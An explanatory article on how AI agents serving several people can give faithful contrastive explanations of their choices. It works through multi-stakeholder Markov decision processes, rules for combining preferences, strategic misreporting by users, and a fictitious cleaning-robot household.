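# How AI agents that serve several people can explain why they chose one action over another

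## The problem and a worked example

An AI agent is a program or machine that chooses actions by itself to reach an objective. Many agents act for several people at once. A household robot works for everyone in the flat, a scheduling program draws up timetables for a staff of teachers, and a language model in a group chat takes requests from whoever is typing. When those people want different things, the agent will sometimes do something one of them dislikes, and that person may ask why. A truthful answer has to cover how much weight the agent gave each person relative to the others, and which of their wishes and which of the agent's predictions determined its choice.

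Research on explaining AI decisions mostly developed around a simpler case, in which one person deals with one system and everybody agrees on what the system is for. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) point out in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that when other people are involved, the person asking for an explanation may not know the system's goal, because it depends on the others' preferences. For example, a passenger whose shared taxi drops a stranger off first cannot tell whether the order was sensible.

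The true answer may also be unwelcome in a way that explanations to a single user seldom are. When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant can hope to learn what to change. But a person who lost out to a housemate may have nothing to change, because the agent understood the request correctly, gave it full weight, and still decided in the housemate's favor.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) presents a framework for robots that act without waiting for a command, first for a single user and then for several. With several users, the robot has to learn what each one values and resolve the inconsistencies. In a household, it may need some hierarchy of control or ownership to do so, and an honest explanation of its choices then has to include that hierarchy. The framework also separates clarifications, which correct the robot's beliefs about what a user values, from explanations,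 which correct the user's beliefs about the world and the robot's actions. People in a household can be wrong about one another too, and an explanation may have to correct those beliefs.

Explaining an action is harder still when it is part of a sequence. Methods built for one-off decisions, such as classifying an image, often score how much each input feature counted. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such a score can show which features influenced an action without explaining how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. They also list multiple objectives among the things that make a plan hard to communicate, and an agent serving three people has at least three objectives.

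In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing household chores and collected 1,893 questions they would ask such a robot. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and participants rated them second-lowest in importance among twelve categories. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with difficult situations and make sure it acted correctly. But the 15 videos show robots folding laundry, cooking and tidying up, and none shows one member of a household losing out to another. The low rating is therefore weak evidence about people who have just lost out and want to know why. A few participants did think of shared control without prompting; one asked, "Are other humans able to give you tasks?"

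### What the agent computes

A *stakeholder* is a person whose preferences or interests the agent should consider. A *user* is a stakeholder who also gives the agent input. For example, a baby asleep in the next room is a stakeholder but not a user.

Researchers often model step-by-step decisions as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP with a set of states, which are the ways the world can be, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the expected immediate payoff of that step. The MDP also includes the probability of starting in each state and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. The agent knows which state it is in and is uncertain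 only about what its actions will lead to. For a cleaning robot, a state might record the hour, whether the floor is clean and who is asleep.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Each policy has a *value function*, which gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows that policy. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

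V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, for each state an action might lead to, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of that state and weights the sum by the state's probability. It then chooses the action with the highest total. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so explaining why the agent chose one action can require looking many steps ahead.

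An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. A version for several stakeholders has a separate reward function for each person and keeps the same states, actions and probabilities. The *value to a person* of an action is the total reward that person can expect if the agent takes the action and follows its policy afterwards. Each action therefore has a list of values, one per person, and the agent needs a *combining rule* to choose an action based on these lists. It might choose the action with the largest sum, or the one that gives the worst-off person the highest value.

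An agent can rule out some options before applying any such rule. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call a policy *Pareto-optimal* if every other policy that is better for one person is worse for somebody else. If a policy fails this test, the agent could help one person without making anyone else worse off. They calculate each person's expected benefit using that person's own beliefs about the world, which may differ from other people's. An agent that uses one set of predictions for everybody is a simpler case. Usually many options pass the test, and they differ in whom they favour.

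### What a why-question asks

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton took explaining an event to mean giving its causes. On this view, a cause can explain an event even if nobody has explained the cause, so the explanation still holds when a child keeps asking why. But any event has many causes, and most of them are useless as answers. For example, oxygen and a spark are both causes of a fire, though normally only the spark explains it.

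In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that which cause explains an event depends on the question being asked. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization by the government's failure to stock food reserves. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why famine came this year and not last year, while the missing reserves may explain why it came to India and not to some other country. Lipton calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the questioner has in mind the *foil*. Here the fact is the same in both questions, but the foil differs, so the right answer does too. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this rather than that?" by giving the differences between fact and foil that decided the outcome.

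Lipton reached this account by criticizing two others, and an AI agent's answers can have the faults he found in both. The first account explains the fact and then observes that the fact ruled out the foil, so the same explanation would serve for every foil the fact excludes. An agent that always replied "because that option had the highest score" would be explaining its choices this way, and its answer would not tell a person what was wrong with a particular alternative.

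The other account, from the philosopher David Lewis, explains a choice by citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. His invitation from Monash explains the choice, but his wish to be among good friends does not, because he had friends at both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton instead requires a real difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. By this standard, an agent cannot explain why it chose one action over another by citing a consideration that counted equally for both, however heavily it weighed.

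Fact and foil need not exclude each other. One can ask why Jane rather than Frank won a prize even if the committee sometimes awards two. Housemates will often ask questions like this. One of them can sensibly ask, "Why did the robot do what she asked and not what I asked?" even when the robot had time for both.

Lipton also explained why people name a foil. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different earlier if it had not happened, which is hopelessly vague because an event can fail to happen in many ways. A foil picks out one of those ways and holds fixed the background it shares with the event. If a car belches black smoke, a complete scientific derivation of the smoke would help the owner little, because many of its causes also make the engine run. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally points to what needs repair.

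Lipton identifies a gap in the account. In real life, fact and foil differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences pull against others. He leaves open what an explanation must contain in such cases. This is the normal situation for an agent that serves several people, because an alternative that suits one of them better will often suit another worse.

The theory reached AI research mainly through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concludes that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, "Because she was hot" is a good answer. It is a poor answer to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning,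 since the heat would explain either action.

Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every why-question has a hidden foil. In their view, some simply ask, typically out of curiosity, for the chain of causes behind a fact, while contrastive questions tend to follow a surprise. The dispute matters little here, because a person who complains about an agent's choice had usually expected or wanted something else, which is the foil.

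Two other kinds of explanation are easy to confuse with contrastive ones. A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how to change the application so that it succeeds next time. A *causal attribution* is a claim about which inputs or predictions made the agent choose as it did, and how much each mattered.

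One of Miller's examples helps distinguish the three. An imaginary program sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their features, and it has labelled one picture a beetle.

- A causal attribution covers everything that contributed to the label: six legs, two eyes, compound eyes, two wings, no stinger.
- A contrastive explanation for someone who expected a spider can stop at the legs, because a beetle has six and a spider eight.
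- A counterfactual explanation might be that with five eyes instead of two the picture would have counted as a fly. In Miller's table of features that is the smallest change that yields a different label.

The last of these is correct but doesn't help the person who expected a spider. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticises existing techniques because they commonly take the nearest alternative outcome as the foil and ignore what the person was thinking. When there are only two possible labels, the nearest alternative is the only one, and the distinction between contrastive and counterfactual explanations becomes less clear.

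A counterfactual explanation can also address the person's own foil. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) defines counterfactual explanations by the past events that would have brought the foil about. Such an explanation still has to describe a change big enough to produce the foil. Turning the beetle into a textbook spider takes eight legs, eight eyes, no compound eyes and no wings, while the contrastive answer only had to mention the legs.

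The word "counterfactual" causes some of the confusion. Miller uses it only for an imagined change to a cause, and uses "foil" for an imagined alternative to the outcome. People seem to imagine changes to causes even when they judge simple physical events. In an experiment that Miller recounts, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide near a gate. Their eyes traced the path that one ball would have taken without the collision.

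Miller also insists that causal attribution alone is not explanation. If a program only extracts a chain of causes and displays it, viewers have to work out the explanation themselves, and most lay users will not manage it. It is also not enough to give two full accounts, one of the fact and one of the foil, and leave the person to find the difference. Miller judged that most AI work on contrastive questions did not yet identify that difference.

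### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may want to know what produced the choice or may be challenging the agent to show that the choice was good. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, uses *justification* to mean an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

Philosophers similarly distinguish reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her action is still right, and the reduction in obesity justifies it but does not explain why she acted.

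When an agent chooses by calculation, whatever entered the calculation and affected the result corresponds to the minister's motive. Suppose a delivery robot takes the back lane only because it is shorter, though it is also quieter. Telling the neighbours only that the lane is quieter justifies the choice without explaining it. The encyclopedia entry adds that some reasons explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone to act. If the lane looks shorter only because of an error in the robot's map, the error is such a reason.

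A *faithful explanation* is one whose stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice. Miller is less strict, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better when the aim is to win trust. That seems unwise with several stakeholders, because the agent could find something in almost any outcome to please the person asking. If it routinely mentioned that, nobody would learn whose interest had prevailed. Kraus and colleagues, who want explanations to raise people's satisfaction, assume that the system will give only true ones. Truth is too weak a requirement here, because the agent could truthfully say that the back lane is quiet even if the quiet played no part in its choice.

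Even if an agent's explanation is faithful and reports its calculation exactly, the person who lost out can still object that the calculation was unfair. But an exact report at least lets people argue about the calculation the agent actually used.

### Four steps from question to answer

Nashed and colleagues list four steps in producing an explanation. A close reading of Miller inspired the list, which they had not seen spelled out in earlier work on explaining the plans of AI systems.

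1. Find the question, which means settling the fact and the foil.
2. Find the causes of the choice, of which there may be many.
3. Select the few that are worth telling.
4. Express them in a form that a person can follow, such as speech, text or images.

They regard every step as an open research problem. Their method mainly finds causes, by tracing them through the calculation that solves an MDP, and assumes the question is already specified. In practice the question is often incomplete. Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named an alternative.

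An explanation has to be selective, because people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. According to Miller, they choose one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. This makes it harder for an agent built on an MDP to explain its choices, which depend on probabilities throughout.

Having several stakeholders affects each step. Two people can ask about the same action but have different foils. The causes will include what other people wanted, so the reason owed to one person may be a private fact about another. Wording that satisfies the person who gained from a choice may annoy the person who lost out.

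### The cleaning robot

The following household and its numbers are fictitious. A cleaning robot serves three people who share a flat. Ana is a light sleeper. Ben has guests coming at 8 am and wants the floor clean by then. Cal pays for the power. All three have told the robot what matters to them, so they are users as well as stakeholders. The robot will clean once, at 9 pm, 2 am or 7 am, and it picks the time in advance.

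For each possible time, the robot predicts how likely Ana is to stay asleep and how likely the floor is to be clean by eight. The value to Ana is 10 times the first probability, and the value to Ben is 10 times the second. The value to Cal needs no prediction because it depends only on the price of power at that hour, and it is higher when power is cheaper.

| Cleaning time | Chance that Ana sleeps on | Chance that the floor is clean by eight | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Value to Cal | Sum |
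|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 am | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| 7 am | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

This is close to the smallest MDP in which people can disagree about what the agent should do. The agent makes one decision, and chance determines the outcome. Ana's reward is 10 if she stays asleep and 0 if she wakes, so the value to her of cleaning at 7 am is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Because no more decisions follow, the future-value term in the Bellman equation is zero and the discount factor has no effect.

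All three times are Pareto-optimal, since each is better than each of the others for at least one person. The robot therefore needs a rule for combining Ana's, Ben's and Cal's scores. It weights the scores equally and chooses the time with the highest sum, which is 2 am.

In the morning Ana asks why it did not clean at 7 am instead.

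## Choosing a policy for several people

To answer Ana, the robot has to explain how it chose 2 am. With the same predictions and preferences, some other combining rules would have let her sleep.

The calculation for one person is an ordinary one. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the value to person i of action a in state s, and π for the agent's policy:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))]

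This equation resembles the Bellman equation, but the reward function Rᵢ belongs to one person. It also has no maximum, because after the first step the agent follows one policy for everybody rather than the policy that would suit person i best. Solving the equation once for each person gives a list of values for every action. A combining rule, in mathematical form, is a function that turns such a list into a single number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) calls this a scalarization function.

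### Four combining rules

The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's value by a weight and adds the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular choice for MDPs with several objectives. They are convenient because the agent can add the weighted rewards at each step and treat the total as the reward of one imaginary person, which leaves an ordinary MDP that standard methods can solve.

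A sum with equal weights is also impartial, since an extra point counts the same whoever receives it. But it doesn't depend on how the points are divided. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the sum is higher when one person gets 10 and another gets 0 than when both get 4. They imagine a logistics company whose agent maximizes completed deliveries and neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the weights for those locations, the agent neglects others instead.

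An agent can instead protect the worst-off person by choosing the action whose lowest value for any person is highest. But this rule ignores how much everyone else loses. For example, it prefers 5 points for each of three people to 4.9 for one and 9 for the other two. It also cannot choose between two actions that are equally good for the worst-off person, so Fan and colleagues describe a version that then compares the next-lowest values.

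Multiplying the values is a compromise. Economists call the result *Nash welfare*, though strictly that is the nth root of the product for n people, which ranks actions in the same order. A point counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Raising one person from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising another from 8 to 9 increases it by only an eighth. But if any one person gets zero, the product is zero however well the others do, and negative values make it meaningless. Fan and colleagues therefore consider only policies that leave nobody with a negative total, and they add a small constant to each total to handle zeros.

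Under strict priority, the agent ranks the people, and the second person's values matter only among the actions that are best for the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent this way, improving each objective in turn without making the earlier ones worse. Strict priority is easy to explain and suits a household where one person owns the robot. However, the slightest gain to the first person outweighs any loss to the rest. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a form that allows some slack, in which a traveller might accept any route up to 20% slower than the fastest.

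The first three rules give these scores for the cleaning robot:

| Combining rule | 9 pm | 2 am | 7 am | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values | 15 | 19 | 17 | 2 am |
| Lowest value | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 am |
| Product of the values | 72 | 81 | 175 | 7 am |

Under strict priority, any of the three times can be chosen, depending on how the people are ranked. Putting Ana first gives 7 am, and putting Cal first gives 2 am. If Ben comes first, 9 pm and 2 am tie at 9 points, so the next person decides. Ana would choose 9 pm, and Cal would choose 2 am. If Ben is still first but will accept any time at least half as good as his best option, all three times are acceptable to him, and Ana gets 7 am if she comes second.

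The rule is therefore one of the causes of the choice. If the robot told Ana only that Ben wanted a clean floor and that power was cheap at 2 am, it would leave out the rule. Both facts would have been true even if the robot had cleaned at 7 am.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, treat the sum, the product and the lowest value as members of one family, the generalized p-means:

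M(p) = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the values to the n people, all positive. Setting p = 1 gives the average, which ranks actions as the sum does. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest value. Fan and colleagues note that for every p below 1, moving some value from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, provided the transfer does not simply reverse their positions. The cleaning robot switches from 2 am to 7 am only when p drops below about 0.6, so a household that cares somewhat about equality, with p between about 0.6 and 1, could still have the robot clean at 2 am and wake Ana.

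Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can produce very different policies, and that most existing work assumes somebody has chosen p. They suggest computing a small portfolio of policies that includes a near-best policy for every p. They tested this on a simulated taxi, simulated disaster relief, and a phone-based health programme for mothers in India. In each test, a portfolio of at most ten policies came close to the best for every p. In Ana's flat, 2 am and 7 am are enough to cover the whole family of rules.

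A portfolio also makes it easier to ask people what they want. Roijers and colleagues observe that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The housemates might struggle to agree on a value for p but could discuss whether they prefer 2 am or 7 am. They could also justify a rule with principles they all accept, or have the agent choose by weighing arguments.

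Bargaining experiments offer some evidence about which outcomes people consider fair. In experiments by Herreiner and Puppe, described in *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024), participants looked mainly for equal outcomes. That would favour 7 am, where the values run from 5 to 7, over 2 am, where they run from 1 to 9. But people may judge a shared robot's choices differently from bargains they make with each other.

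### Units and zero points

Adding values assumes one point means the same for everybody. Suppose Ana had used a scale twice as long, so her values were 4, 2 and 14. The sums would be 17, 20 and 24, and the robot would clean at 7 am, although nothing about her sleep would have changed.

Hosseini notes that the usual criteria for dividing goods fairly avoid such comparisons. For example, an allocation is envy-free if nobody, judging by their own values, prefers another person's share to their own. This doesn't help the housemates, who all get the same cleaning time and have no separate shares to compare.

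The order of the products does not depend on the units, because doubling Ana's values doubles all three products. Fan and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that gathers gold, gems and swords. An agent that maximized a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximized Nash welfare gathered about the same mix in both cases.

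But products depend on where each person's zero is. If Ana adds 2 to each of her values, the products become 144, 243 and 225, and 2 am wins, even though her preferences are the same. The sum rule would still make the same choice, because every option gains the same 2 points.

It is not obvious which outcome should count as zero. If zero is the value each person gets when the robot does nothing, the product can fail to rank the options. For example, if Ana would certainly sleep through a night without cleaning, doing nothing is worth 10 to her, so all three cleaning times are losses and her values for them are negative.

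The lowest value depends on both the units and the zero points. Strict priority without slack avoids this problem because it uses only each person's own ranking of the actions.

Some researchers fix the scale by convention. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes in one model that each person's values add up to 1. Rescaling the housemates' values this way gives sums of about 0.81 for 9 pm, 0.99 for 2 am and 1.20 for 7 am. The robot would let Ana sleep, because nearly all her value lies in one option while Ben and Cal spread theirs more evenly. The convention may be reasonable, but it decides the outcome here, so an honest explanation would have to mention it.

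### Options that a weighted sum cannot reach

Some reasonable options would not be chosen under any set of weights. Suppose the robot could also clean at 6 am, and that this was worth 5.5 to each person. Every other time is worse for somebody, so 6 am is Pareto-optimal. The worst-off person at 6 am also does better than the worst-off person at any other time. But no set of weights would make the robot choose 6 am.

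To see why, suppose the robot held a lottery with an 80% chance of 7 am and a 20% chance of 2 am. Ana's expected value would be 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and Ben's and Cal's would each be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. The lottery is better than 6 am for all three, so its weighted sum is higher whatever the weights. That sum is an average of the sums for 7 am and 2 am, so at least one of those times must also have a higher sum than 6 am.

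In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if the agent may choose at random. They also prove that these sums can miss some if the agent must use a *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three Pareto-optimal policies, of which weighted sums reach only two.

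Qiu and colleagues recommend another rule, Tchebycheff scalarization. For each person, the agent measures how far an option falls short of the best that person could have had, and multiplies the shortfall by a weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls in the flat are 5 points for 9 pm, 6 for 2 am, 4 for 7 am and 3.5 for 6 am, so the agent picks 6 am. Changing the weights can make the agent choose any Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones. The agent can also explain its choice simply, by saying that at 6 am nobody falls more than 3.5 points short of their best option.

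Drawing lots can be better still, raising the lowest expected value from 5 to 5.8 even without the 6 am option. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if a rule's score always improves when one person gains and nobody else loses, the best policy under that rule is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that random policies help fairness.

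Roijers and colleagues caution that tossing a coin may be inappropriate for some decisions, such as a patient's treatment. A coin toss would also make the robot's answer to Ana less satisfying. On a night when the toss came out as 2 am, the robot would have to say that it chose 2 am because of the toss, and then explain why it was choosing at random.

A lottery can look fair on average even though every outcome is unfair. Fan and colleagues imagine a coin toss that gives one of two people 1 point and the other nothing. Each person can expect half a point on average, but one of them always gets nothing. They therefore apply the combining rule to what people actually receive in each outcome, then average the results. Under this method, giving both people slightly less than half a point for certain scores higher than the coin toss.

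*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite position, that fair treatment requires applying the rule to expected values. Kim and colleagues sensibly suggest that what people actually receive matters more when the agent will act once, and that expected values matter more when it will follow the same policy many times. The scores in the table above use expected values, which suit a robot that cleans every night better than one choosing when to clean on the night before Ana's exam.

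### Choices that depend on the past

With a weighted sum, the best action in a state is the same however the agent got there, so the Bellman equation can be applied state by state. Other rules generally lack this property, because scoring the total rewards gives a different result from scoring the rewards at each step and adding the scores.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that maximizes the lower of two people's totals. In one state, it can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to what they already have.

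- If they have 3 points each, (4, 4) brings them to 7 and 7, while (0, 5) would leave the first person with only 3.
- If the first has 5 and the second has none, (4, 4) leaves the second with 4, while (0, 5) brings both to 5.

The right action changes even though the state and the available rewards are the same. In Fan and colleagues' household example, an assistant buying dessert for people with different tastes should consider who got their favourite last week.

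An agent without such a memory can do very badly. Fan and colleagues describe a case in which one of n people receives a point at random, and the agent must then give a point to everyone except one person. An agent that remembers who received the first point can leave that person out, so everybody ends with one point. Without that memory, it has only a 1 in n chance of leaving out the right person, and otherwise somebody ends with nothing.

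Storing everyone's running totals as part of the state may make the number of states unmanageable. Fan and colleagues instead adapted Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions from experience. Their version adds what each person has received so far to an estimate of what that person will receive later, and picks the action with the best combined result. In simulations, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum they could find. In a taxi simulation, no set of weights they tried served every route.

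The method does not guarantee the best policy. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when each action has only one possible result. The problem is easier when the agent maximizes the product of people's expected values. For that case, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the best policy with a single optimization over how often the agent takes each action in each state.

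Strict priority with slack has a similar problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that variants of Q-learning perform very poorly on it in most cases, because the values they must learn depend on more than the current state.

If the robot cleaned every night and tried to even out the housemates' totals over a week, it might choose 7 am tonight because it woke Ana on Monday and Tuesday. An explanation that mentioned only tonight's values would leave out that reason.

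### Keeping each person's values separate

An agent that uses a weighted sum can merge everybody's rewards before planning. This saves computation, but it can make the choice impossible to explain later. The cleaning robot would have only the total scores, 19 for 2 am and 17 for 7 am, with no record of who had gained and who had lost.

Storing a separate value for each person takes more memory. In Fan and colleagues' method, the table of values grows in proportion to the number of people, and they found that learning also slowed. An agent can avoid some of this by keeping the separate reward functions and its predictions, and solving the equation for Qᵢ only when somebody asks. It also needs a record of the rule, the weights and the scales it used.

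None of this is possible if the people's preferences were never kept separate. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fair Agents* that training language models on human feedback tends to treat disagreements between the people who give it as noise. A model that learned to combine preferences in this way has no list of individual values to base an explanation on.

### When people misreport what they want

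So far the robot has accepted everyone's values without question. Suppose each housemate reports a value for each time directly, and Ana reports 10 instead of 7 for 7 am. The sum for 7 am rises from 17 to 20, so it beats 2 am and Ana sleeps. Ben and Cal could respond by each reporting 10 for 2 am, which would then win again with 21. After a few rounds of this, the robot would learn little from the reports about what anybody wanted.

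If the robot protected the worst-off person by maximizing the lowest value, people would still be tempted to misreport their values. Ana overstated one value, but Cal could get 2 am by understating the values of the other two times and reporting both as 0.

Fickinger and colleagues study this problem as a *multi-principal assistance game*. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person whose preferences it has to learn, and that person wants it to learn them correctly. In the multi-principal game, the robot serves a group of people whose interests diverge, so each person may gain by misleading it.

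They apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. If the robot chooses without randomness, and each person always has a best strategy regardless of what the others do, then either one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. The result holds when people care much less about what happens while the robot is learning than about what it does afterwards.

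Their proposed remedy gives people's choices real consequences while the robot is still learning. They model this phase as a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice among fixed options (the name comes from slot machines). The robot can choose an option itself or let one of the people choose. It sees which option the person picks but not how much the person enjoys it. Someone who picks an inferior option to mislead the robot has to live with the result. The longer people control the robot before it takes over, the less they gain by misleading it.

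A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), quantifies the effect for three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. When a vote only announces a preference, one third of the possible sets of preferences give a person some reason to vote strategically. The share falls to one ninth when people also experience the option they vote for and care about that as much as about the robot's later choice.

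Even honest demonstrations may reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest sum, 0.8, but neither person would pick it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have the robot carry out each person's request only if that person has not made it before. People who prefer to get good things early will then request options in order of preference. An option earns 1 point for being someone's first request, 1/2 for being the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. At the end, the robot picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its points. There is a 50% overall chance that the robot instead stops early and picks among all the options with equal probability.

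In the flat, Ana would rank the times 7 am, 9 pm, 2 am, and Cal would rank them 2 am, 7 am, 9 pm. Ben likes 9 pm and 2 am equally. If he ranks 9 pm first and 7 am last, all three times earn 11/6 points and the robot picks one at random. The rankings are honest but don't show how strongly anyone feels. With M options, the highest achievable total satisfaction can exceed the expected total by a factor that grows no faster than √(M log M).

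*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that learn from people's comparisons between outcomes. It shows that existing methods based on the sum of people's values and those based on the lowest value both reward misreporting. With one sum-based method, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. However, in the worst case, a method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total for k people, or a third for three housemates.

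One proposed partial remedy is to estimate what each person cares about and take the median across people, with an allowance for uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, people then have little to gain from lying, and the resulting policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, though a household of three is far from that limit.

In a simplified version, the median values for the three cleaning times are 4, 9 and 5, so 2 am wins with 9. If Ana exaggerates and reports 10 for 7 am, the median for that time stays at 5 and the result doesn't change. But the median would also stay at 5 if 7 am really were worth 10 to her, so this method can ignore a strong preference even when it is sincere.

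Explanations can make misreporting easier. If the robot tells Ana that 7 am lost 17 to 19, she learns that reporting three more points for it would have made it win. Leaving out the scores would give her less to exploit but would also make the answer harder for her to check.

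## Finding the alternative the person has in mind

Ana asked why the robot did not clean at 7 am, so its answer should compare 7 am with 2 am. If she had asked only "Why 2 am?", she might have meant "rather than 9 pm", perhaps because the robot used to clean in the evening. Choosing 2 am over 9 pm changes the value to Ana by −1, to Ben by 0 and to Cal by +5, so the price of Cal's power decided the choice. Ben's guests are irrelevant to that comparison because the floor is equally likely to be clean by eight either way. They matter if she meant "rather than 7 am", because starting at seven often leaves the floor dirty at eight.

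Wachowiak and colleagues found that questions like this are common. The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask, "Rather than when?" It can also guess. Ana values 7 am far above the other times, so she probably has that time in mind. Cal's alternative is harder to guess because 2 am is already Cal's best time, and Cal may be asking out of curiosity or surprise at a change of routine. Some systems pick the alternative from the Pareto-optimal options, but the person may never have thought of that option.

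### Covering every alternative the person might mean

An agent that can neither ask nor guess can prepare for all the likely alternatives at once. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a way to do this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose actions by consulting explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A *goal-plan tree* represents these, with a goal at the top, smaller goals as branches, and actions at the tips. At some branching points the agent must do everything below, and at others it picks one option. An option may be available only if a certain condition holds.

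Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has poor but free coffee, and getting it takes a staff card, either the agent's own or somebody else's. A colleague has decent free coffee in her office, if she is in. A shop sells good coffee at a high price. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six parts:

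- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- The colleague was not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using somebody else's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Suppose the person asks, "Why your own card rather than somebody else's?" Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation. The agent leaves out the goals and conditions that the chosen action and the foil share. It also leaves out conditions that only its earlier actions needed, assuming that a person who asks about this action found the earlier ones unsurprising. It keeps what mattered when it chose between the two paths, which is that it had its own card and preferred to use it. It doesn't mention the wish for kitchen coffee, because either card would have satisfied it.

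The filter is coarse. If the foil is going to the shop, Winikoff's definitions keep all six parts, including the colleague's absence. Her absence ruled out coffee in her office but made no difference to the shop option, so by Lipton's standard it does not belong in the answer.

When the person names no foil, the agent lists the valid ones, which are the first steps of other options it could have started. It then keeps every part of the explanation that passes the filter for at least one of them. In the coffee example this brings back all six parts, because the person might have expected a trip to the shop. Covering every valid foil can therefore undo all the filtering. The cleaning robot has only two foils, so it could tell Ana that 2 am was better than 9 pm on the price of power, and better than 7 am on the price of power and the chance of a clean floor combined.

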